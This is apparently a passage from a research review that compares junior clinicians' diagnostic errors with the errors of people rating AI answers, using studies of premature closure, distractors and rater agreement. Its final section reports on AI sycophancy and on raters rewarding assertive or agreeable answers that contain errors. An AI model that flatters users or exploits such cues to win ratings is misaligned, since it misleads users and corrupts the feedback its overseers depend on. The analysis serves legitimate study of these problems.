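| Premature closure | 29 | 9.5% | 4.1% |
| Giving a finding too much or too little weight | 28 | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Finding no diagnosis at all | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Gaps in skill or knowledge account for 41% of the errors. One student noted that a blood culture had grown acid-resistant rods, which point to tuberculosis, but could not remember which pathogen stains that way and wrote "infection". Another looked for a collapsed lung in a patient who had one, reported no sign of it, and diagnosed a virus.

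The leading cause and the number of students who were wrong both varied from case to case. The last column gives the share of those students who had not opened some important piece of information.

| Correct diagnosis | Students wrong, of 88 | Leading cause, as a share of errors on that case | Missed key information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-node reentry tachycardia (a fast heart rhythm) | 72 (82%) | Skills, 38% | 14% |
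| Tuberculosis | 51 (58%) | Knowledge, 45% | 53% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 45 (51%) | Skills, 42% | 13% |
| Hyperventilation | 43 (49%) | Misidentification, 30% | 35% |
| Uremia (a result of kidney failure) | 33 (38%) | Context generation and weighting, 30% each | 12% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 32 (36%) | Skills, 47% | 56% |
| Myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) | 28 (32%) | Context generation and misidentification, 36% each | 68% |
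| Aortic stenosis (narrowed heart valve) | 3 (3%) | Context generation, 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The stated total is 304, but the published counts add up to 302 by cause and 307 by case. These differences are too small to affect the pattern.

Symmetric noise would give every case the same error rate. If that rate were 43%, the observed rate among 88 students would fall between about 33% and 54% on nearly all cases. The actual rates ranged from 3% to 82%. The Bradley-Terry model allows a higher error rate on hard questions than on easy ones, but never above 50%, and most students were wrong on three of the eight cases.

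Those three cases resemble majority-wrong pairs, except that students could name any diagnosis, so the correct one may still have been the most common answer. When raters compare only two answers, all those who are wrong pick the same worse answer, so a wrong majority always makes it the most common choice.

Reviewing more of the available information would have helped students in some cases but not others. Most who missed myocarditis had skipped some of the key information, and only the echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) could establish that diagnosis. Of those who missed the fast heart rhythm, 86% had opened all the key information. They had the electrocardiogram but did not recognize what it showed.

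Braun and colleagues' data show that errors cluster on certain content, but no student saw the same case twice, so they could not test whether individuals repeat their mistakes. Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, also found that errors were tied to content in 836 cases from incident reports, malpractice claims, hospital case conferences and focus groups. They extracted 661 pitfalls specific to one disease and only 21 that applied generally. Because there were nearly as many pitfalls as cases, their collection is better evidence that errors are specific than that any one of them is frequent.

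### Why a count of causes is not a flip rate

A flip rate is the number of wrong judgements divided by all judgements of the same kind, including the correct ones. A count of errors by cause leaves out the correct judgements, so it can mislead about how often each cause leads to an error. In Braun and colleagues' data, 15 of 88 students (17%) failed the COPD case for lack of skill, and 27 of 88 (31%) failed the fast heart rhythm case for the same reason. Yet inadequate skills caused a larger share of the errors on COPD (47%) than on the heart rhythm (38%).

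*Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) covers 247 patients with shortness of breath whom 72 residents treated in five Dutch hospitals. Experienced internists reviewed the patients' records for wrong, late or missed diagnoses, and separately for reasoning faults that could lead to such errors. They found a diagnostic error in 34 cases (13.8%) and at least one reasoning fault in 163 (66%).

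Of the 34 errors, 28 involved a reasoning fault. That is 82%, which suggests that faulty reasoning is very dangerous. But 135 patients whose residents made a reasoning fault still received the right diagnosis. The chance of an error given a fault follows from Bayes' rule:

P(error given fault) = P(fault given error) × P(error) / P(fault) = 0.82 × 0.138 / 0.66 = 0.17

Of the faulty workups, 17% ended in a wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 84 sound ones, or 7%. Faults more than doubled the risk, but residents still reached the right diagnosis in about five of every six faulty workups. Calculating the 17% from the 82% also requires knowing how common errors and faults are among all patients, and collections of known errors do not contain that information.

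An error rate depends on the mix of cases it covers, even when it has a proper denominator. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that radiologists made errors on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, but on only about 4% of studies in ordinary practice, where many images are normal. A reader who misses 33% of abnormal films and never raises a false alarm would be wrong on 3.3% of all films if one in ten is abnormal, and on 16.5% if half are, with no change in ability. The average flip rate in a preference dataset likewise depends on the mix of comparisons developers include.

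A clinical error rate also has to be converted before it can be used as a flip rate, because diagnosis is usually open-ended. If the Munich students had chosen between just two diagnoses for each case, they would probably have been wrong less than 43% of the time, since some would have recognized an answer they could not produce.

### Interns, residents and practicing physicians

Reported error rates are lower among qualified doctors than among the Munich students, but the settings differ too much for the figures to show how error rates change with experience. The residents in the Dutch hospitals had supervisors, and their 13.8% error rate is a share of all the patients reviewed. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* summarizes earlier studies of patients in general, which found errors in 5% to 13% of outpatients and 5% to 23% of inpatients.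 Braun and colleagues, by contrast, wrote cases that depended on one decisive test result or on careful weighing of the evidence.

Trainee radiologists are easier to study because a senior radiologist routinely checks their reports. Radiologists at one institution agreed with 69% of 508 trainee reports on plain radiographs and found minor discrepancies in 21% and major ones in 10%, according to *An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees*. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports that postgraduates and consultants disagreed on 14% of 1,250 CT scans, with major discrepancies in 6%. Phua and colleagues had earlier found similar rates of 15.1% and 7.3%. Each percentage is a share of all the images in the sample, and a discrepancy is a disagreement with a senior colleague, who can also be wrong.

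Discrepancy rates varied by body part, at 17% for the abdomen and 16% for the brain. Less is known about the direction of trainees' errors. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* cites work by Briggs and colleagues, who found that preliminary reports on the brain often miss subtle bleeding and small masses. Such errors tend to make reports describe scans as normal when they are not.

Trainees did not improve steadily with each year of training in the radiograph study. Radiologists agreed with 70% of first-year trainees' reports, 71% of second-year, 58% of third-year and 75% of fourth-year reports. The difference between the first and fourth years could be due to chance, and the drop in the third year has no obvious explanation. More senior trainees may have read harder images, which would hide some of their improvement.

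The residents' own accounts in the Dutch study help separate random from structured error. A researcher asked 48 of them to explain their actions and classified the causes of 476 reasoning faults. In 58%, the resident had acted deliberately without knowing that the action was wrong. Another 26% were slips or lapses, such as forgetting a test or failing to notice a result. The rest were knowing departures from good practice (4%) and actions the resident had taken but not recorded (12%). The first group looks structured. For example, one resident never checked for pulsus paradoxus, an abnormal fall in blood pressure on breathing in, because "to me, it is never an important factor". That resident would presumably omit the check for the next patient too. Slips and lapses, which were less than half as common, are closer to the random mistakes that symmetric noise describes.

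These percentages are shares of reasoning faults, most of which caused no harm. They are based on explanations residents gave months later, and Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that the residents may have wanted to look good. The reviewers were also inconsistent. When two of them read the same record, kappa was 0.28 for whether it contained any fault and 0.51 for whether the diagnosis was wrong.

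### Do reasoning habits change during the first year of practice?

Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, followed 25 interns (doctors in their first year after medical school) at an Australian hospital. In each quarter of the year, the interns faced one of four staged emergencies, with a computerized mannequin as the patient and actors as the staff. In one, the patient was unconscious from a painkiller overdose after a prescription mistake. The nurse and the patient asked questions to draw out the intern's thinking, and two assessors later watched the videos and recorded the cognitive errors they saw.

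The assessors recorded "search satisfying", in which the intern stopped looking for other problems after finding one, in 90% of the 70 sessions. They recorded premature closure in 78.6% and anchoring, or fixating on an early feature of the case, in 75.7%. The odds of each error did not change significantly over the year, although the interns' teamwork and leadership improved.

This is weak evidence that such habits last. The odds ratio for premature closure was 0.75, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the odds falling by almost half to a slight rise. Prakash and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

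The assessors counted habits of thought in all sessions, whether or not the intern got the diagnosis right. Interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions. Prakash and colleagues give this as 85.1%, so they must have had a verdict for only 67. Premature closure occurred in 55 sessions. Even if it occurred in every session without a correct diagnosis, at least 42 of those 55 ended with the right answer. Stopping early might well lead to a wrong diagnosis in a case where the intern's first idea is wrong.

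### Hindsight in the classification of errors

Reviewers usually already know that a decision was wrong when they classify the error. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how knowing the outcome affects the biases reviewers identify. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases the doctor in each case had shown. The ending implied that the doctor had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

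In a study by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after a bad outcome. They agreed on which biases were present barely more than chance would predict, with kappas between 0.000 and 0.044. A summary of the study notes that the physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were not novices, but it also describes the cases as ambiguous, which would have made agreement harder.

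Doctors explaining errors they know they made report about as many biases as the physicians in this experiment did after a bad outcome. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, a course that teaches residents to spot biases, 24 residents each presented a case of their own and identified an average of 3.7 biases in it. Eleven also named a gap in knowledge. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians about their most memorable diagnostic error and gave them ten biases to choose from. The physicians attributed an average of 3.1 biases to each error, most often anchoring (60.0%) and premature closure (58.5%). The lists of biases differed, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Without a matching set of successful diagnoses, we also can't tell how many of these biases would have turned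 up anyway.

Hindsight affects Graber and colleagues' 100 cases too, since all of them were known errors. Braun and colleagues partly guarded against it by fixing the correct diagnosis and the steps towards it before any student saw a case. But their coder knew which diagnoses were wrong, and coded explanations only of the wrong ones. A developer who has seen the expert reference labels and then asks why raters chose the worse answer would face the same problem.

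### Premature closure: a bias or a gap in knowledge?

Researchers disagree about whether premature closure explains errors or only describes them. Some regard it as a flaw in thinking that can mislead even a doctor who knows the relevant medicine. Others regard it as a symptom of missing knowledge, because a doctor who does not know that a disease can produce the patient's symptoms will not consider it, and will seem to have stopped looking too soon.

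In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking produce errors. They attributed these errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge instead of faulty processing. The usual account of bias, by contrast, blames errors on fast thinking.

Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, had already argued against an earlier version of this view. They cite an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts, of which 20% involved diagnostic errors. Reviewers found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of the diagnostic cases but attributed only 3% of all the malpractice cases to a knowledge deficit. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the two percentages have different denominators. If all of those knowledge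 deficits led to diagnostic errors, they would account for 15% of the diagnostic cases. The reviewers also knew that each patient had sued, which is when people find the most faults in reasoning.

Royce and colleagues cite better evidence from an experiment by Krupat and colleagues, who introduced contradictory information midway through four cases. Senior physicians were no more accurate than residents or medical students, and tended to stick with their first impression despite the new facts. If errors came only from missing knowledge, the senior physicians should have done better. But the experiment used four cases designed to contain conflicting evidence, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

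Comparisons across levels of training suggest that beginners' main problem is a lack of knowledge. Gaps in skill or knowledge were the main cause of 41% of the Munich students' errors, while premature closure was the main cause of about 10%. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* lists misidentification, premature closure and faulty context generation as the most common causes of error among practicing physicians. Watari and colleagues found that physicians were much less likely to blame cognitive bias for errors from their first two years after graduation (odds ratio 0.12, with a wide confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.58). The residents in that survey most often cited a lack of knowledge and experience.

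Braun and colleagues infer from such comparisons that premature closure increases with expertise, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that missing knowledge causes it. But the studies report premature closure as a share of errors, and that share can rise even if the rate per case stays the same. Suppose that in every 100 cases students make 20 errors from missing knowledge and 5 from premature closure, while specialists make 2 and 5. Premature closure then accounts for 20% of students' errors and 71% of specialists' errors, although it is equally frequent in both groups.

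The disagreement is partly over words. Royce and colleagues write that even in the malpractice cases attributed to a knowledge deficit, the doctor was familiar with the diagnosis but did not consider it. When a doctor has knowledge but does not retrieve it at the right moment, Norman and colleagues still count that as a lack of access. Each side can therefore see its own explanation in the same missed diagnosis.

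A direct test of whether missing knowledge explains these errors would involve checking whether the clinician knew the disease. Prakash and colleagues came close by having a senior doctor question each intern at the end of the session. All the interns knew how the four conditions present, yet the assessors recorded premature closure in more than three-quarters of sessions. This suggests that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. But many interns had gaps in their knowledge of treatment, the questioning followed no fixed format, and Prakash and colleagues accept that some of the cognitive errors they recorded may have come from a lack of knowledge.

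In a noise model, these errors would be structured whether clinicians lack knowledge or habitually settle on a diagnosis too early, but the affected cases would differ. We would expect errors on particular diseases if the cause is missing knowledge, and on any disease that resembles a more familiar one if clinicians settle too early.

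## Whether junior clinicians are a fair model for people who rate AI answers

Clinical studies are relevant to AI training only if people who rate AI answers make similar kinds of mistakes. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Junior clinicians make structured errors.
2. People who rate AI answers also judge matters they do not fully understand.
3. Judging an answer calls on the same abilities as making a diagnosis.
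4. Raters' errors will therefore be structured too.

The best-supported part of the first premise is that errors cluster on particular cases. The Munich students' error rates ranged from 3% to 82% depending on the case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 6,342 medical students that found about 80% of the error variance at the level of the individual item. There is less evidence that the same person repeats the same mistake. The other two premises are more open to dispute.

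### Do raters judge beyond their competence?

Many people who rate AI answers lack the expertise to check some of them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes raters as typically crowdsourced workers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that experts must evaluate medical advice, but that crowdsourcing is often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale. People ask chatbots about medicine, law and programming, so a crowd worker rating a broad sample of answers will get some outside their expertise.

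Developers have not always selected raters for their knowledge. Coyne quotes Anthropic researchers who chose crowd workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A rater chosen for conversational skill may still miss a wrong drug dose.

Other projects use experts. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, used specialists in 30 subjects at $250 an hour, but still needed several pilot rounds to improve agreement. The comparison with junior clinicians therefore fits large crowdsourced datasets better than small expert ones.

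### How choosing an answer differs from making a diagnosis

Some differences between diagnosing patients and rating AI answers should reduce structured error among raters. A student who cannot recall the name of a disease may still recognize it in an answer. Raters also don't have to decide which tests to look at, whereas most of the Munich students who missed myocarditis had skipped some of the key information. If both answers contain the same mistake, a rater who overlooks it can still choose correctly.

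Having only two options also changes the effect of ignorance, which then pushes choices in one direction only if something draws uninformed raters to one of the answers. Suppose 60% of raters lack the knowledge to judge a pair, and the rest choose correctly. If the two answers look equally good to the uninformed raters, half of them pick the worse one, and 30% of all choices are wrong. That is a high flip rate, but guessing alone cannot produce a majority-wrong pair, because the choices would split evenly even if nobody knew anything. If the worse answer instead repeats a common misconception and 90% of the uninformed raters choose it, 54% of all choices are wrong, and the pair is majority-wrong.

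Fluent text makes this more likely. A mistaken AI answer often includes an argument for its conclusion, and its length or confident tone may make it more appealing. A patient's symptoms can resemble those of another disease, but they do not come with an argument for the wrong diagnosis.

Differences in training, time and incentives have mixed effects on the kind of error raters make. Clinicians study for years and sometimes find out what happened to their patients, while crowd workers may have only written instructions. Less training leaves more gaps in knowledge, which favors structured error. Haste and low stakes are more likely to cause slips and arbitrary choices, which are closer to random error.

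An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters are often only weakly committed to their choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

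The page no longer showed the two answers side by side, so much of this could be because raters forgot what they had read. We also cannot tell from this result whether the original choices were wrong. But if raters are so weakly committed to many of their choices, some of their errors are probably more random than a clinician's considered misdiagnosis.

### Structured differences in harm ratings

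Ghafouri and colleagues provide direct evidence that raters differ systematically. The more consistent half of raters in the PluriHarms dataset scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. But the dataset's design makes it hard to call either group mistaken.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, recruited 100 people online to rate the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The participants rated what users might ask an AI system, not the system's answers, and were told to use their own values and judgement. The researchers also favoured borderline requests, aiming to draw 64% from the middle three of 11 harm levels. A small shift in scores will therefore reverse more majority verdicts on this set than on an ordinary one.

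The measure of inconsistency has a further problem. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as a type of harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped the same rater's scores at random. This adjusts for raters who use only a small part of the scale, but it can penalize good judgement. Imagine two themes, each with many mild requests and many severe ones:

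- One rater scores every mild request 20 and every severe one 80. These scores vary as much within each theme as they do overall, so the ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.
- Another rater ignores severity, scoring everything in one theme 90 and everything in the other 50. The ratio is 0, so this rater counts as perfectly consistent.

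The requests in PluriHarms vary in severity because Li and colleagues generated them at graded levels of harm. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been paying attention to those levels.

The headline figures also need careful reading. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To count reversed verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) compared with drawing from everyone, while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150), so 11.3% is probably a better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

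A smaller analysis in the same paper comes closer to measuring error. The researchers picked four pairs of similar requests in which they considered one clearly more harmful. In 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%), a rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points lower than the other. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic account of abuse lasting several days. If the researchers were right about which request was worse, these are errors. Four pairs are too few to show whether such errors cluster on particular content.

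### How often physicians agree

Qualified doctors often disagree with one another when they rate AI answers, so inexperience may not be the cause of most rating errors. HealthBench, a dataset for testing medical AI, includes 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an AI answer met a stated criterion, such as seeking missing context. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, is therefore roughly 0.36.

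Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their judgements, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas compare the remaining 81.8% with the 80% found among medical students. The similarity is weak support for the analogy, because the 81.8% combines real differences in the quality of the answers with disagreements about particular cases and random slips.

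The finding about missing information is more useful. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This effect explained only about 3% of the variance. Raters do not gather evidence as clinicians do, but gaps in the evidence can still affect their judgements.

Agreement was lower still in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of clinics in Nairobi where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible errors. A panel of 108 physicians graded the clinicians' notes, and two physicians independently graded each of 1,387 visits. On whether the notes contained a clinically meaningful error, kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. On a five-point scale, the two physicians' scores were within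 one point of each other for 66% to 78% of visits, depending on the aspect of care. Scores chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time. The physicians had received training and an example of each score. However, they were grading human clinicians' work, so the study is only indirect evidence about rating AI answers.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to rate the same 50 errors by AI systems. The raters agreed little on whether an error could cause moderate or severe harm (kappa = 0.16).

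These studies show that even experts find such judgements difficult, so one physician's opinion is a poor reference standard. They do not show whether the mistakes are structured. Two physicians might disagree because they make random mistakes, have different gaps in knowledge, or accept different levels of risk.

### Novices and experts judging the same answers

A better test of the analogy is to compare less and more experienced raters on identical answers. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, using 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information service. Three doctors compared the service's answers with those of ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. The doctors were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a specialist with 23.

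| | Resident, 1 year | Resident, 4 years | Specialist, 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physician's answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Reported a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Reported a factual error in the physician's answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The residents chose almost exactly as the specialist did, despite reporting fewer factual errors. This challenges the premise that choosing the better answer and finding errors call on the same abilities, since a rater can pick the better answer without finding everything wrong with the other. But the choice was unusually easy because the physicians' answers were much better, and all three doctors could nearly always tell which answer came from the chatbot. When two answers are close in quality, an error that only the specialist notices could decide which is better. The study also had only one doctor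 at each level, and nobody independently checked the errors they reported.

Experience made little difference to physicians' preferences in a survey by Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*. The 52 physicians ranked answers that two AI systems and doctors on an online forum had given to patients' questions. At every level of experience, they ranked the doctors' answers last on average. Only nine had practiced for more than 15 years, and the instructions said there was no right or wrong order, so the survey cannot show whether more experienced physicians judged more accurately.

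Larger gaps appear between experts and people with no relevant training. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Castilho and colleagues found that crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, across 11 languages, and suggested that the crowd workers might not notice subtle differences between translations. This fits the analogy, which predicts that raters who lack knowledge will be too lenient.

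*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers' ratings of summaries with experts' ratings. The median crowd rating agreed with the experts much less than two AI judges did on coherence, consistency and relevance. Taking a median removes some random error, so part of the remaining gap may come from mistakes the workers share. Careless answers could also contribute, since the median of a few arbitrary scores is still fairly arbitrary.

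Untrained raters also disagree more with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, experts' agreement was 0.80 on how well answers soothed the user and 0.69 on how well they reframed the problem. Lay raters' agreement, measured with a closely related statistic, was 0.27 and 0.26. Such low agreement points to random error or to individual differences in how the lay raters understood the task, since a shared misconception would have made them agree more.

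Raters can disagree widely and still lean one way on average. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared passages by professional writers and AI systems. When the AI worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the others leaned towards the AI on writing quality. The untrained readers barely agreed with each other on individual passages (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). Collecting more ratings from them would average out this disagreement but not their lean towards AI.

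That tendency may not be an error. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that a group of mostly lay readers prioritized readability and rich language, and no test can settle whether they should, as a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. Experts also have biases. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants trusted inaccurate medical answers too much, but physicians rated AI answers as less accurate when they knew the source. Treating every difference from the experts as a novice's mistake would therefore treat some of the experts' biases as correct.

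### What carries over from clinical studies

The Munich students' 43% error rate could correspond to very different flip rates if they had instead chosen between a correct and an incorrect diagnosis, depending on how persuasive the incorrect one was. If the students who failed had all recognized the correct diagnosis, the flip rate could have been zero. If they had all guessed, it would have been about 22%. If they had all chosen a persuasive wrong diagnosis, it would have been 43%, or higher if that diagnosis had also misled students who would have succeeded unaided.

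Error rates measured on one AI model's output may not apply even to another model's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert judges preferred human writing over prompted AI writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay judges did. After the researchers trained the AI further on the work of particular authors, both groups preferred the AI's writing and the gap fell to 6.7 points.

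The kinds of error junior clinicians make are more likely to carry over to rating AI answers than their error rates are, because some of the causes affect both tasks. A student who doesn't know that acid-resistant rods point to tuberculosis could miss the diagnosis in a patient and could also accept an AI answer that misses it. A doctor who is reluctant to call a finding abnormal may be equally reluctant to call an answer harmful. Failing to order a test has a weaker parallel in rating, since the rater usually sees only what the dataset provides. The clinical studies are therefore most useful as a guide to which mistakes to look for. Measuring how often raters make them requires expert reference labels for the AI answers.

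## Errors drawn by a misleading cue

A misleading cue is a noticeable feature that draws raters to an answer without making it better, such as a confident tone or agreement with something the user said. The errors it causes are structured, because anyone who can see the feature can predict which answer raters will tend to favor. The cue causes errors only when the worse answer has it. If the better answer has it, raters choose correctly more often, though partly for the wrong reason.

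Researchers can test whether a feature is a cue by adding it to a case or an answer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether judgements change.

### Distracting findings in patient cases

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 58 fourth-year students to diagnose 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had versions with and without a distractor, a detail that strongly suggests one disease but is unrelated to the patient's actual problem. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis and the distractor was a past operation for prostate cancer, so the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error that matched the distractor. Each student saw four cases without a distractor, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end.

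| Distracting finding | Mean accuracy | Errors matching the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 |

An early distractor lowered students' accuracy by 16 percentage points and raised the rate of wrong diagnoses that matched it by 20 points. Other wrong diagnoses became no more common, whereas random error would have spread the extra errors across other diagnoses too. Even without the distractor, students gave the matching diagnosis 13% of the time, so some of these wrong answers were tempting anyway.

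Students also read faster after an early distractor, spending 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, although they accept that students may have read on only to confirm their first idea. The instructions probably made the effect larger, because they told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct".

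Qualified doctors make the same kind of mistake. *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014) reports an experiment in which 72 residents in Rotterdam diagnosed six simple and six complex cases. On the complex cases, an early distractor cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.18, while accuracy with a late distractor was 0.36. The researchers concluded that late distractors had no effect, but that may be too strong. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) reports average accuracy over all 12 cases in the same experiment, which was 0.54 without a distractor, 0.39 with an early one and 0.44 with a late one.

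Schmidt and colleagues also describe two experiments in which patients behaved aggressively, distrustfully or with contempt. Residents' accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.54 in one and from 0.51 to 0.41 in the other. Rudeness is distracting but does not point to any particular disease. A similar distraction in comparison data would raise the flip rate on some pairs without favoring one kind of answer, so it would do less damage than a misleading cue.

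### Recently seen diseases

A cue can also come from outside the case. Doctors who have just seen a disease may diagnose it in the next patient who looks similar, an effect called availability bias. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested this in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). Thirty-six residents first evaluated suggested diagnoses for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different causes.

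Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. First-year residents did better on the look-alikes, scoring 2.03 on them and 1.42 on the others, so there was no overall effect. Both groups improved when they went back over the look-alike cases and systematically reviewed the findings.

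A second experiment found that reading about a disease was enough to lower doctors' scores on similar cases. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

Larger experiments have not reliably reproduced the effect. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's method with 117 residents and found no significant bias. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no overall effect among 62 residents. Only the half who knew less about the features that separate similar diseases leaned towards the recently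 seen diagnosis. They gave it in an average of 0.97 of four cases after seeing it, compared with 0.61 otherwise (p = 0.06). This suggests that teaching could protect doctors, an idea that *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* tested with 91 residents.

Schmidt and colleagues combined five experiments and estimated that accuracy fell by an average of 12 percentage points for cues inside the case and 15 for recently seen diseases. The second figure is higher than the evidence supports, because all five experiments had found an effect and the calculation includes only the second-year residents from the 2010 study. The evidence for cues inside the case is more consistent, so for raters of AI answers, the wording of an answer is a greater concern than what they judged a few minutes earlier.

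### Confident, long and agreeable answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone | Factual errors reported by crowd workers | Factual errors found by researchers |
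|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each tone. They also acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. But the workers' and researchers' percentages differ by 22 points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones, which is hard to explain by chance.

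Raters' general impression of an answer can also mislead them. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer under the wrong question, crowd workers reported more factual errors in it, although its facts had not changed. Raters who scored overall quality preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Their scores also correlated with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

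Researchers have studied agreement with the user more closely than any other cue. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with a separate weight for each feature.

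Agreement was one of the best predictors of raters' choices even after controlling for truthfulness, although raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% equals a score difference of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model, so a cue of that size can change the majority choice only when two answers are otherwise nearly equal.

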